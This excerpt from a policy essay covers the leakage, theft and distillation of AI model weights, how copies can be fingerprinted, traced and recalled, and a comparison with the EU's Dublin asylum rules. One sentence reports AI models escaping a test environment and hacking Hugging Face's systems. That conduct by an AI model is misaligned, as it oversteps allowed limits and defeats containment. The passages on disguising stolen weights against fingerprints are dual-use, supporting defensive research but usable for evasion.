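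The effect of a restriction therefore depends on what it restricts. A licensing rule that keeps Heron with its developer holds the yearly risk at 1%, but a rule that makes foreign customers distrust remote access can raise the risk if they respond by demanding their own copies.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

The two best-known leaks of weights both began with someone who had lawful access. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for the files under a licence that forbade commercial use, and Meta decided each application case by case. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and people began to share them through BitTorrent. Meta asked websites to take copies down but couldn't recall the ones people had already downloaded.

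No government had limited access to LLaMA, so the only restriction was Meta's own. If Meta had published the weights for everyone, there would have been nothing to leak, so in that narrow sense the restriction caused the unauthorised copying. But without the restriction, the same files would have spread lawfully and probably at least as widely. In July 2023, Meta released its next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

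A tighter restriction might have prevented the leak of Meta's weights. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, only as a service, and its weights have never appeared in public. Unmet demand alone evidently doesn't cause a leak. Meta had sent its weights to many researchers, most of whom had little to lose by passing them on, while OpenAI gave its weights to almost nobody outside the company.

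The second leak came in late January 2024, when an unknown user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed version of an old model that Mistral had built from Llama 2. Mensch called the employee "over-enthusiastic". He suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, and did not demand that the file be removed.

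This customer already had the model, so the employee didn't leak it to gain access. The same was probably true of whoever first released LLaMA. The simple cost-benefit comparison therefore doesn't fit leaks well, because the leaker is usually not the person who benefits. A restriction could still matter indirectly, if the leaker resents it or wants to help people who can't get access, but nobody has established that in either case. The leaks are better evidence for the calculation about extra hosts, since each new recipient was another place the weights could leak from.

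### Encryption controls in the 1990s

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann published PGP, a free program for encrypting email. He later wrote that he published it that year because a US Senate bill had called on makers of communications equipment to give the government access to users' messages. Copies of PGP soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had broken export law, then closed the case in 1996 without charges.

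Of all the cases, this is the best evidence that the prospect of a rule can lead someone to release software sooner. But the bill concerned surveillance inside the United States, and Zimmermann was giving away a program he had written himself. The export controls do little to explain why foreigners copied PGP, since they would have copied a good free program anyway. The controls made it unlawful for someone in the United States to send them the program.

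People also found lawful ways around the controls, which covered source code in electronic form but not in printed books. PGP's supporters printed its code, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages into computers. Foreign companies wrote their own encryption software too. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University and their colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

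Most foreign users accepted a weaker product instead. Netscape, for example, sold browsers with 40-bit encryption keys abroad, while American customers could get 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker had 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as many to try with the American version. The export version was easy to get and worked well enough for most people, at least until researchers showed how quickly they could break it.

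In 1996 the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption to less strict controls under the Commerce Department. The Foreign Policy In Focus article attributes the change to the failure to contain published mathematics, and it predicts that controls on AI models will fail for the same reason. The comparison is good for published weights but weaker for closed ones. A skilled programmer could write encryption software from a published description at almost no cost, but recreating a leading model's weights from a description would still require paying for the training.

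### Smuggled chips

Export controls have clearly caused chip smuggling. Nobody in China would pay a smuggler for an Nvidia chip they could order from a dealer, so most of this smuggling wouldn't happen without the controls.

On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added the cloud company Megaspeed, several related companies and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, to its Entity List. Companies on the list need a licence to buy AI chips and other advanced American technology. US authorities had investigated Megaspeed since 2024 over suspicions that it was diverting chips to China. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* adds that a listing is a trade measure and doesn't prove a crime.

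Experts also disagree about how much the listing will hurt Megaspeed. The former White House official Chris McGuire argues that it will barely affect the company's purchases, because Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan and the department left out a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made products. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that BIS will refuse Megaspeed a licence by default.

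Export controls can still limit China's supply of chips when some are smuggled in. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports comments to investors by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that were leaked in July 2026. Liang said that a shortage of chips was holding China back, and that DeepSeek needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, or 8%. If smugglers had been able to bring in as many Nvidia chips as DeepSeek could use, Liang would have had little reason to complain about the shortage of Huawei chips.

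This result doesn't apply to weights, because smugglers have to deliver every chip separately, while stolen weights can be copied. If controls stop the lawful sale of a million chips and smugglers deliver 200,000, buyers get 80% fewer chips. If security stops 99 attempts to steal Heron and the hundredth succeeds, the thief can give a copy to everyone who wanted one. Controls on chips can therefore succeed by making smuggling slow and expensive, but a developer can keep weights secret only by stopping every attempt to steal them.

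### Distillation by companies without lawful access

Most of the recent accusations against Chinese developers concern distillation. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic accused Alibaba of nearly 29 million more in a June letter to a Senate committee. OpenAI has also told a House committee that DeepSeek employees found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

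Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the developers went through resellers. Without that restriction, they could have used accounts in their own names, at least until Anthropic noticed what they were doing. The restriction therefore probably explains the fraudulent accounts, but is less likely to explain the distillation itself. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, so a Chinese developer with an ordinary account would still have broken the terms.

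People also distil models when nobody has restricted their access. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University trained a small model called Alpaca, starting from LLaMA and using 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. They still had access to OpenAI's models, and they used distillation because it was cheap, at less than $600.

Shortages of chips probably do make distillation more attractive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a developer can ask an American model an expensive question once and reuse the answer. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, the Reuters report published in The Straits Times, draws on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve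 a version of Qwen. But a developer with plenty of chips would also want to save money, and distillation is common in other countries, according to the report.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a developer needs advanced chips to distil on a large scale. Training on the answers takes less computing power than this might suggest. Assume that Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each and that it trained a model the size of Kimi K3 on them once, using 1,000 H100 chips:

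- 3.4 million × 2,000 = 6.8 billion tokens
- 6 × 104 billion weights × 6.8 billion tokens ≈ 4.2 × 10^21 operations
- 4.2 × 10^21 ÷ (4 × 10^17 operations a second) ≈ 10,500 seconds, or about three hours

Training a model on another model's answers takes far fewer chips than producing a model that can learn from them. The developer first has to train the model on trillions of tokens, and a few billion tokens of distilled answers can't replace that training. Chip controls can therefore encourage distillation while limiting how much a developer gains from it.

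### The dispute over Kimi K3

The US government took up the companies' complaints in April 2026. On 22 April a House committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible for such campaigns and allow sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The next day the White House sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, which describes foreign campaigns, mainly from China, that use coordinated proxy accounts (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). Michael Kratsios, who signed it, promised to work with American companies to identify these activities (quoted in PBS News, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, 2026).

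Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of distilling Fable to create Kimi K3. In the same article, Semafor's technology editor objects that nobody can stop software at the border. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, by Shepard and Eastland, reports that China rejected the claims about unfair distillation and warned that it would answer any penalties with its own.

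The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, which accused six Chinese companies in September, gave more detail in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3, and that distillation was the core of all six companies' AI development.

The timing limits how much Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. Apart from three days in June, Anthropic's customers couldn't use Fable 5 until 1 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had only a few weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them before releasing K3. That might be long enough to improve a nearly finished model, but hardly long enough to build one with 2.8 trillion weights.

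Some of the agencies' other dates don't match the models' release dates. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had published the first versions of R1 and V3 by January 2025. It updated both later, which may explain some of the confusion, but the list is a poor guide to which models' answers DeepSeek used to train each of them. The agencies also name GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to download, so no access restriction could have provoked Moonshot to distill it.

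Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, along with advances in engineering and algorithms. Transformer says nobody knows what share of K3's advanced abilities came from distillation, and so doubts how much sanctions would achieve.

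The US government doesn't seem to have imposed any sanctions for distillation by early December 2026. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Commerce listed companies in November because of chips, and its previous additions were in October 2025, Fakti.bg reports. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that distillation isn't illegal in itself and that export controls didn't cover it as of June.

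Technical safeguards may have had more effect than the threats. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. If that is right, tighter restrictions slowed the company instead of driving it to something worse. However, the report relies on one anonymous source for this claim, and Z.AI found a lawful alternative. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion.

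Safeguards can also affect honest customers. The three agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so the answers are less useful for training. A researcher who asks thousands of similar questions for a legitimate study might get worse answers without knowing it.

### Whether thieves respond to rules or to value

The opposing view is that people steal a model because it is valuable, whatever the export rules are. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* reports that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to five American AI companies that the theft of advanced weights by China could wipe out the US lead. A hostile intelligence service would want Heron's weights even if A let it buy access to the model, because the developer couldn't monitor a private copy and nobody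 could switch it off.

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights roughly indicates what different attackers could spend. It sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
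| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in ordinary operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

If a model is worth $200 million to a government, a $10 million operation to copy it makes sense even with a 10% chance of success, because the average gain is $20 million. The option of buying access hardly changes this calculation.

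Security affects it much more. If better protection cut the chance of success to 2%, the average gain would fall to $4 million and the operation would no longer be worth its cost. RAND recommended keeping copies on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. Similar measures would help foreign hosts. In the earlier example, cutting each host's yearly risk from 2% to 0.5% would lower the chance of at least one loss from 19% to about 6%. A licensing rule that requires good security can therefore reduce theft, even if a ban alone might encourage it.

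RAND assumed in its estimates that people carry out the attacks, but AI can now do some of the work. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.5 a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The Foreign Policy In Focus article reports that the model completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and newer models do better. In July 2026 Transformer reported that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. Defences that met RAND's third level in 2024 may no longer stop the same criminals.

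There is little public information about how well developers protect their weights today. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, but did not claim that they would stop the most capable states. Leading developers don't seem to have published independent audits against RAND's levels since then. Khanna asked the five companies how they protect their weights and requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to gain illegal access to them.

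As of early December 2026, there still appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's closed weights, though some thefts may have gone unnoticed. The scale of the distillation campaigns suggests that the companies behind them didn't have Claude's weights, because a company with its own copy could ask it as many questions as it liked without thousands of fraudulent accounts. A state agency might still have a copy that it doesn't share with them.

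In May 2022 Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, started copying confidential files to a private account. The files described the company's AI computing systems rather than model weights. The United States introduced its first broad controls on AI chip exports to China that October, so they can't have prompted Ding to start, although they may have made the files more valuable later. A jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets in January 2026. If the companies gave Khanna the dates of attempts to steal their weights, Congress could check whether attempts increased after a restriction.

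## Can a copy be traced and recalled?

A host can refuse to run stolen weights only if it can recognise them. An exact copy is easy to recognise, but copies get harder to recognise as people change the weights, and recalling every copy is harder still.

### Hashes for exact copies

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from all the data in a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit code, and two different files have practically no chance of sharing one. Heron's developer could give the model's hash to hosts and repositories, which could then check uploads against it without seeing the original. If the developer also gave the hash to a regulator on the day training ended, it could later prove that it had the file by then.

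But if a thief changes a single weight by a tiny amount, the hash will be completely different, even though the model works as before. Honest users change the hash too, for example when they compress a model from 16 bits per weight to four. So although a matching hash is excellent evidence of a copy, a different hash does little to rule one out.

### Marks planted in training

A developer can also mark a model by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret question, then ask a suspected copy the same question. An unmarked model may give the same answer by chance. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of 1,024 such questions on unmarked public models. For most questions, most models had less than a 10% chance of giving the marked answer. If the chance were 10% for every question and the answers were independent, an examiner who asked ten questions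 and required five marked answers would wrongly identify an unmarked model as a copy about 0.16% of the time.

Further training can erase the marks. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) compares three schemes on three models after further training on chat data. One older scheme failed completely on all three models. Another failed on two and kept 40% of its marks on the third. The paper's own scheme kept all its marks.

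A developer could plant a different mark in each licensed copy. If Heron turned up in F with the mark from C's copy, the leak must have started with that copy, though the mark wouldn't show whether the host sold it or lost it. Two dishonest hosts could compare their files to find and remove the marks. The method also can't trace models already in circulation, as *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) points out, because the developer has to add the marks before release.

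### How REEF compares two models

A fingerprint uses features that a model already has, so it can work on models released without marks. It should still match after someone modifies the model, and it shouldn't match an unrelated model with the same architecture. It identifies a family of related models rather than a single model.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare what happens inside two models as they process the same text. Each layer of a model turns a statement into a list of numbers. Related models tend to produce similar numbers for the same pairs of statements, even after further training. The method has five steps:

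1. Give both models the same *m* statements. Zhang and colleagues used 200 from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly.
2. Record the numbers from one layer. Put the suspect's in a table X and the original's in a table Y, with one row per statement. The tables can have different numbers of columns.
3. Calculate K_X = XXᵀ and K_Y = YYᵀ. Each entry measures how similarly one model represents two statements.
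4. Remove the averages using H = I − (1/m)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of *m* ones.
5. Measure how well the two patterns agree:

- HSIC(X, Y) = tr(K_X H K_Y H) ÷ (m − 1)²
- CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) ÷ √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

Here "tr" means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. CKA, or centred kernel alignment, runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for the same pattern.

Suppose there are only three statements and each model produces one number for each. The original gives 1, 2, 3. A suspect that gives 2, 4, 6 scores 1, because only the scale differs. A suspect that gives 1, 3, 2 scores 0.25. After subtracting the averages, the original's list is (−1, 0, 1) and this suspect's is (−1, 1, 0), so the formula reduces to 1² ÷ (2 × 2).

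Reordering the columns of X leaves XXᵀ the same, so a thief can't hide a model from REEF just by shuffling its internal parts. Simple comparisons of weights can fail after such a shuffle.

The table gives some of Zhang and colleagues' results. In the first three rows, the original is Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights.

| Change to the original | REEF score | Direct similarity of weights |
|---|---|---|
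| Further training on 5 million tokens | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| Further training on 700 billion tokens | 0.996 | 0.010 |
| Pruning (removing parts) to 1.3 billion weights | 0.937 | 0 |
| Merging the weights of three other models | 0.937 to 0.964 | 0.999 |

Unrelated models averaged about 0.22 at the same layer. REEF clearly separated the two groups in these tests, even after changes that made the direct comparison fail.

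### False matches and disguises

REEF did less well when other researchers tested it. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to identify the parents of 22 models from a list that included close relatives of the true parent. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 models and in the top three for 21.

In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) compared their method, which compares weights, with REEF on the LeaFBench benchmark. LeaFBench has 149 models built on seven base models, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). At a threshold that would wrongly match 1% of unrelated pairs, REEF caught 63% of the derived models, while Zhang and Goldstein's method caught all of them. REEF also gave scores above 0.9 to some pairs of layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which have no known connection. A court should therefore ask whether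 an expert chose the layers before or after seeing the scores.

A newer tool, described in *modelDNA* (Adil and Aamir, 2026), is designed mainly to avoid false accusations. It combines four measures of the weights and gives no firm verdict when the evidence is weak. It found the right parent for all 13 derived models in the main test and made no false match in 107 unrelated pairs. A tool that wrongly matched nearly 3% of unrelated pairs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no false match in 107 pairs.

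Some disguises damage the model more than the fingerprint. When Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the weights to one part of a small Qwen model, their method still found the match, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 50% to 27%, close to guessing. Rotating the weights in a coordinated way is a better disguise because the model's answers stay the same. Adil and Aamir accept that this can defeat three of their four measures, and don't claim to catch someone who can retrain a model on a large scale. Thieves could also take a model early in training and do most of the training themselves. *SeedPrints* describes existing fingerprints as unreliable during large-scale pretraining, the first and longest stage.

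### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 4 July 2025 a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its 72-billion-parameter model, Pangu Pro MoE, from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), relies on the standard deviation of the weights, which measures how widely they spread around their average.

Each layer of these models has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), which help the model use information from other tokens. Yoon and colleagues calculated one standard deviation for each matrix in each layer, which gave four curves per model. They rescaled each curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculated how closely Pangu's curves followed Qwen's:

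- Query: 0.867
- Key: 0.928
- Value: 0.939
- Output: 0.973
- Average: 0.927

Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, but some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had probably "upcycled" Qwen, which means copying a smaller model's weights into a larger design with several experts and then training the result further.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day, saying its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Pangu's code. Huawei replied that it followed open-source licences and labelled the code it used (zhangxinyue, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's*, 2025). The notice is evidence that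 Huawei reused code, but it could have done that without using Qwen's weights.

Critics argued that standard deviations weren't enough to show that two models were related. A standard deviation reduces millions of weights to one number, which can be the same for very different matrices. HonestAGI later added matches in other parts of the models. According to sweetsky123's re-upload of HonestAGI's work in *LLM-Fingerprint*, one or two overlaps could be coincidence, but Pangu has too many.

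In Zhang and Goldstein's later comparison, the statistic caught 99% of derived models at a 1% rate of false matches. But the benchmark they used, LeaFBench, lacks some kinds of derivation, including enlarged models, so the result is weaker evidence that the statistic can detect upcycling. Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu as a model of unclear origin. The accusation is plausible, but a correlation of 0.927 doesn't prove it.

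Pangu would not have been an unauthorised copy even if someone had proved that it was derived from Qwen 2.5 14B. Alibaba had published Qwen under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others modify and sell the model if they keep the required notices. Huawei's main offence would have been misdescribing where its model came from.

### A false alarm in South Korea

On 1 January 2026 the head of the South Korean company Sionic AI claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model by another South Korean company, Upstage, was derived from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. The claim was based on a 96.8% similarity between some of the models' normalisation weights, which rescale the numbers inside a model (*Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Asia Business Daily). Upstage replied that these weights made up only about 0.0004% of the model (Asia Business Daily).

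Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* attributes the error to the company's use of cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. Normalisation weights are mostly positive and close in value, so even unrelated lists point in nearly the same direction. For example, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.987, although one rises and the other falls. A high score therefore means little without scores from unrelated models for comparison.

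Upstage's chief executive also showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, according to Digital Today. Such records can be much better evidence of independent training than a similarity score. The dispute ended within a week, with technical verification and a public apology (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*).

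### Distillation and evidence from answers

Comparing weights would hardly help with the distillation campaigns that American companies have complained about, because distillation does not copy the original model's weights, and very different weights can produce similar answers. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two random starting points and two sets of text. Their method linked models with the same starting point but not models that shared only their training text. It would also link two models whose developers happened to use the same random starting point, even if neither had copied the other's trained weights.

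If someone trains an open model on another model's outputs, the resulting weights can be used to identify the open model but not the one that produced the outputs. An investigator could trace Alpaca's weights to Meta's LLaMA, but not to the OpenAI model that generated its training examples.

A model's internal activity may faintly resemble that of a model whose outputs it learned from. One model in the REEF tests started from Llama 2 and was also trained on the output probabilities of two other models. Its similarity score was almost 1 against Llama 2, and 0.67 and 0.62 against the others. The two lower scores are well above the average for unrelated models, but they are too low to prove much, given REEF's false matches.

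An investigator who can only use a suspect model through a website has to rely on its answers. Similar answers are weak evidence of copying, because models from different developers often respond to open questions in nearly the same way. Shared unusual knowledge is stronger evidence. In 2024, critics of a project called Llama3-V tested it with rare ancient Chinese inscriptions that another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, had learned to read, and the answers helped expose the copying.

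A developer can also mark its model's answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a way to shift the model's word choices slightly, so that a student model trained on the answers picks up a detectable preference. The test for this preference sets an upper limit on the chance of a false match with a student that wasn't trained on marked answers. In 100 trials with such students, the rate of false matches stayed within that limit.

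Such a result would be good evidence that a model had learned from marked text, but it wouldn't show who collected the text. The student's developer might have used fraudulent accounts, bought a dataset or gathered answers that other people had posted online. Account records could help distinguish these cases. Mistakes can also do serious harm, so *Stemma* (2026), which describes another method based on answers, emphasises results with few false matches.

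### Proof of deletion

Suppose A orders the host in C to delete Heron, and the host shows inspectors an empty drive. The inspectors can't tell from the drive whether the host made a backup last month or an employee took a copy home.

Inspectors can at least prove that one machine no longer holds the file. They disconnect it from the network, fill all its storage with new random data and have it calculate a code from that data and a fresh secret number. Random data can't be compressed, so a machine that still had the weights wouldn't have room for all of it and couldn't produce the right code. The test works only if the inspectors know how much storage the machine really has, and it doesn't cover a drive in another building.

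Proving that no copies remain would require a complete record of every copy made since the file reached C, and assurance that nobody could have read the weights outside the recorded machines. Encryption makes this more realistic. If the host stores Heron only in encrypted form and the key stays inside secure hardware, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten backups. Destroying the key doesn't affect copies of the decrypted weights.

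A developer therefore has to prepare for recall before it sends the weights. Otherwise, a certificate of deletion is only the host's promise, which still has some value because a court can punish the host if the copy turns up later.

### Takedown from a repository

Removing a model from a repository stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded, as Meta found with LLaMA. Similarly, HonestAGI's analysis of Pangu was deleted from GitHub, but people could still read it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Another user soon put it back on GitHub. A takedown is still useful if it happens before many people have the file.

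The repository can use hashes to block identical uploads, but it needs fingerprints to find altered ones. Adil and Aamir's tool checks a model with 7 billion weights in about two minutes and downloads only a small part of it. Hugging Face had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, and more than 60% of its models had no parent model listed. At two minutes per repository, one machine would take 11 years to check them all, and 100 machines would take 40 days. If 1% of unrelated models matched by mistake, the scan would flag about 29,000 of them, so people would have to review the results before removing anything.

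A repository should keep its records when it takes a file down. The upload time, the account and the download logs may be the best evidence of where the copy came from and who has it now.

### What a court could establish today

Suppose Heron's developer sues the company in F that sells a chatbot under another name. If the court can make the company hand over its weights, experts could probably show that the two models are related, unless someone has disguised the copy well.

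How strongly a match suggests copying depends on why investigators tested the model. A test might catch 99% of copies and wrongly flag 1% of unrelated models. If other evidence already made copying as likely as not, a match on that test would raise the probability to 99%. A match found by scanning millions of models with the same test would be much weaker evidence, because most of the matches might be false.

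The court would also need to know which model came first, because the similarity between Heron and the copy doesn't show which was copied from the other. Dated hashes and training checkpoints could settle this. A fingerprint wouldn't show how much computation went into changing the model, so it couldn't establish whether whoever modified it had crossed the EU's one-third limit.

The chain of holders is harder to prove, because the weights don't record who has had them. A mark specific to the copy in C could show where the chain began. For the later steps, the court would need payment records, access logs, messages or witnesses. The company in F might truthfully say that it bought the file from someone who claimed to own it.

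A copy's current location is the hardest thing to establish. Network and payment records may lead to the servers behind a public chatbot, and a court with jurisdiction over the operator could order it to shut them down. But no fingerprint can locate a copy on a disconnected drive, so the court couldn't be sure the thieves hadn't kept one.

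## How model weights differ from people who cross borders

Governments have far more experience of tracing and returning people than files. Europe's Dublin system, which began with a convention signed in 1990, makes one state responsible for each asylum application, even when the applicant has crossed several borders. Many of the people it covers move on to another country without permission, and critics expect roughly the same to happen with weights if the rules are too strict.

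### How the Dublin system chooses a state

The current rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1351* (2024), which applies from 1 July 2026 and repeals the previous law, Dublin III, from the same day. Some accounts give 12 June instead because the European Commission announced that day that its wider package of asylum rules had begun to apply, according to a notice from the EU's asylum agency, EUAA. Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein also take part through treaties (EU Law Analysis, 2024).

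Officials go down a list of criteria in a fixed order and stop at the first one that fits:

1. Family. A child travelling alone normally goes to a state where a parent, sibling or other suitable relative is legally present. An adult can join a close family member who has protection or long-term residence there, or who is still waiting for a first decision.
2. Residence permits and visas. The state that issued one is responsible, even for some that have recently expired.
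3. Diplomas. A state is responsible if the applicant gained a qualification there in the last six years.
4. Lawful entry without a visa, or an application in an airport's transit area.
5. Irregular entry. The first member state that the applicant entered is responsible.

If none of these fits, the state that first registered the application must examine it. Exceptions apply to people who depend on a relative's care and to those who may be a security threat, and any state can choose to examine a case that isn't its responsibility.

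The first-entry rule causes most of the political disputes because it gives the most work to countries on the EU's southern and eastern borders. A state's responsibility under this rule ends if the person applies for asylum more than 20 months after crossing the border, or more than 12 months after coming ashore from a rescue at sea.

To find out where someone has been, officials use Eurodac, an EU database of fingerprints and, since the reform, facial images. It also records which state is responsible. Suppose a woman enters Italy without permission, gives her fingerprints there, and then travels to Germany, where she applies for asylum on 1 March 2027. She has no relatives, visa or diploma in the EU. If Germany finds her in Eurodac the next day, the process runs as follows:

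1. Germany has until 2 April to ask Italy to take her.
2. Italy has two weeks to reply. If it doesn't, the law treats it as having accepted.
3. If Italy accepts on 16 April, Germany must issue a transfer decision by 30 April.
4. Germany must complete the transfer by 16 October, or it becomes responsible for her itself.

If she goes into hiding, Germany can get up to three years from the day it tells Italy. She can appeal to a court, but only on a few grounds, such as a real risk of inhuman treatment in Italy.

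If Eurodac already listed Italy as the responsible state, Germany would send a notification instead of a request. Italy would then have to take her back unless it could show within two weeks that the record was wrong or that its responsibility had ended.

Several of the 2026 changes reduce what people can gain by moving on.

| Rule | Dublin III | Regulation 2024/1351 |
|---|---|---|
| How long responsibility for an irregular entry lasts | 12 months | 20 months |
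| Effect of acting late when sending someone back to a state already responsible | Responsibility could shift to the state where the person was | None; the responsible state must still take the person back |
| Longest deadline for transferring someone in hiding | 18 months | Three years |
| Time outside the EU that ends a state's responsibility | Three months | Nine months |
| Recent diploma | Not a criterion | Makes the state where the applicant earned it responsible |
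| Help for states under pressure | Mostly voluntary | Mandatory, but each state chooses the form |

Applicants also lose most of their right to housing and support in other countries once officials have told them of a transfer decision, though states must still meet their basic needs. The European Parliament's summary presents the law as the first to share responsibilities fairly between member states. Governments can help a country under pressure by taking in applicants, paying money or offering practical help. The pool for 2026 is 21,000 relocations or €420 million, which is €20,000 a person.

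### How many people go back

Eunews (2026) explains that the official statistics count each transfer twice, as outgoing for the state that sends the person and as incoming for the state that receives them. EUAA's *Section 6. Responsibility for an application for international protection* counts 120,000 decisions on outgoing requests in 2025 and about 18,000 completed transfers, or 15 for every 100 decisions. Some of the decisions were refusals and some of the transfers followed requests from the year before, so this ratio isn't quite a success rate.

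*Germany Delivers Only 5% of Requested Asylum Transfers to Other EU Nations* gives Germany's figures for these stages separately. It comes from osna.fm, a minor outlet, but its 2024 transfer count matches that of Eurostat, the EU's statistics office.

| Germany's outgoing cases | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to other states | 74,583 | 35,942 |
| Requests accepted | 44,431 | 23,912 |
| Transfers completed | 5,827 | 5,377 |
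| Transfers as a share of acceptances | 13% | 22% |

The 5% in the headline doesn't match these numbers, which give 8% of requests in 2024 and 15% in 2025. The improvement is also less impressive than it looks, since the share rose only because acceptances fell by 46%. Germany completed 8% fewer transfers in 2025 than in 2024.

Some transfers fail even though the applicant is not in hiding. At the end of 2022, Italy suspended incoming transfers except for family reunification and children travelling alone, and EUAA gives this as the main reason why transfers to Italy have fallen to a record low. Germany completed one transfer to Italy in 2025 out of 6,229 requests. Courts uphold most transfer decisions but overturn some, and one of the main reasons is recent evidence that applicants would struggle to get housing and other basic support in the responsible country.

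Even the completed transfers redistribute few people, because many cancel out. In 2024 Germany sent 5,827 people to other countries and received 4,591, a net outflow of 1,236. France sent 2,624 and received 2,201, a net outflow of 423. The system may still put individuals in the right country, for instance by reuniting families, but it hardly changes how many applicants Germany and France have.

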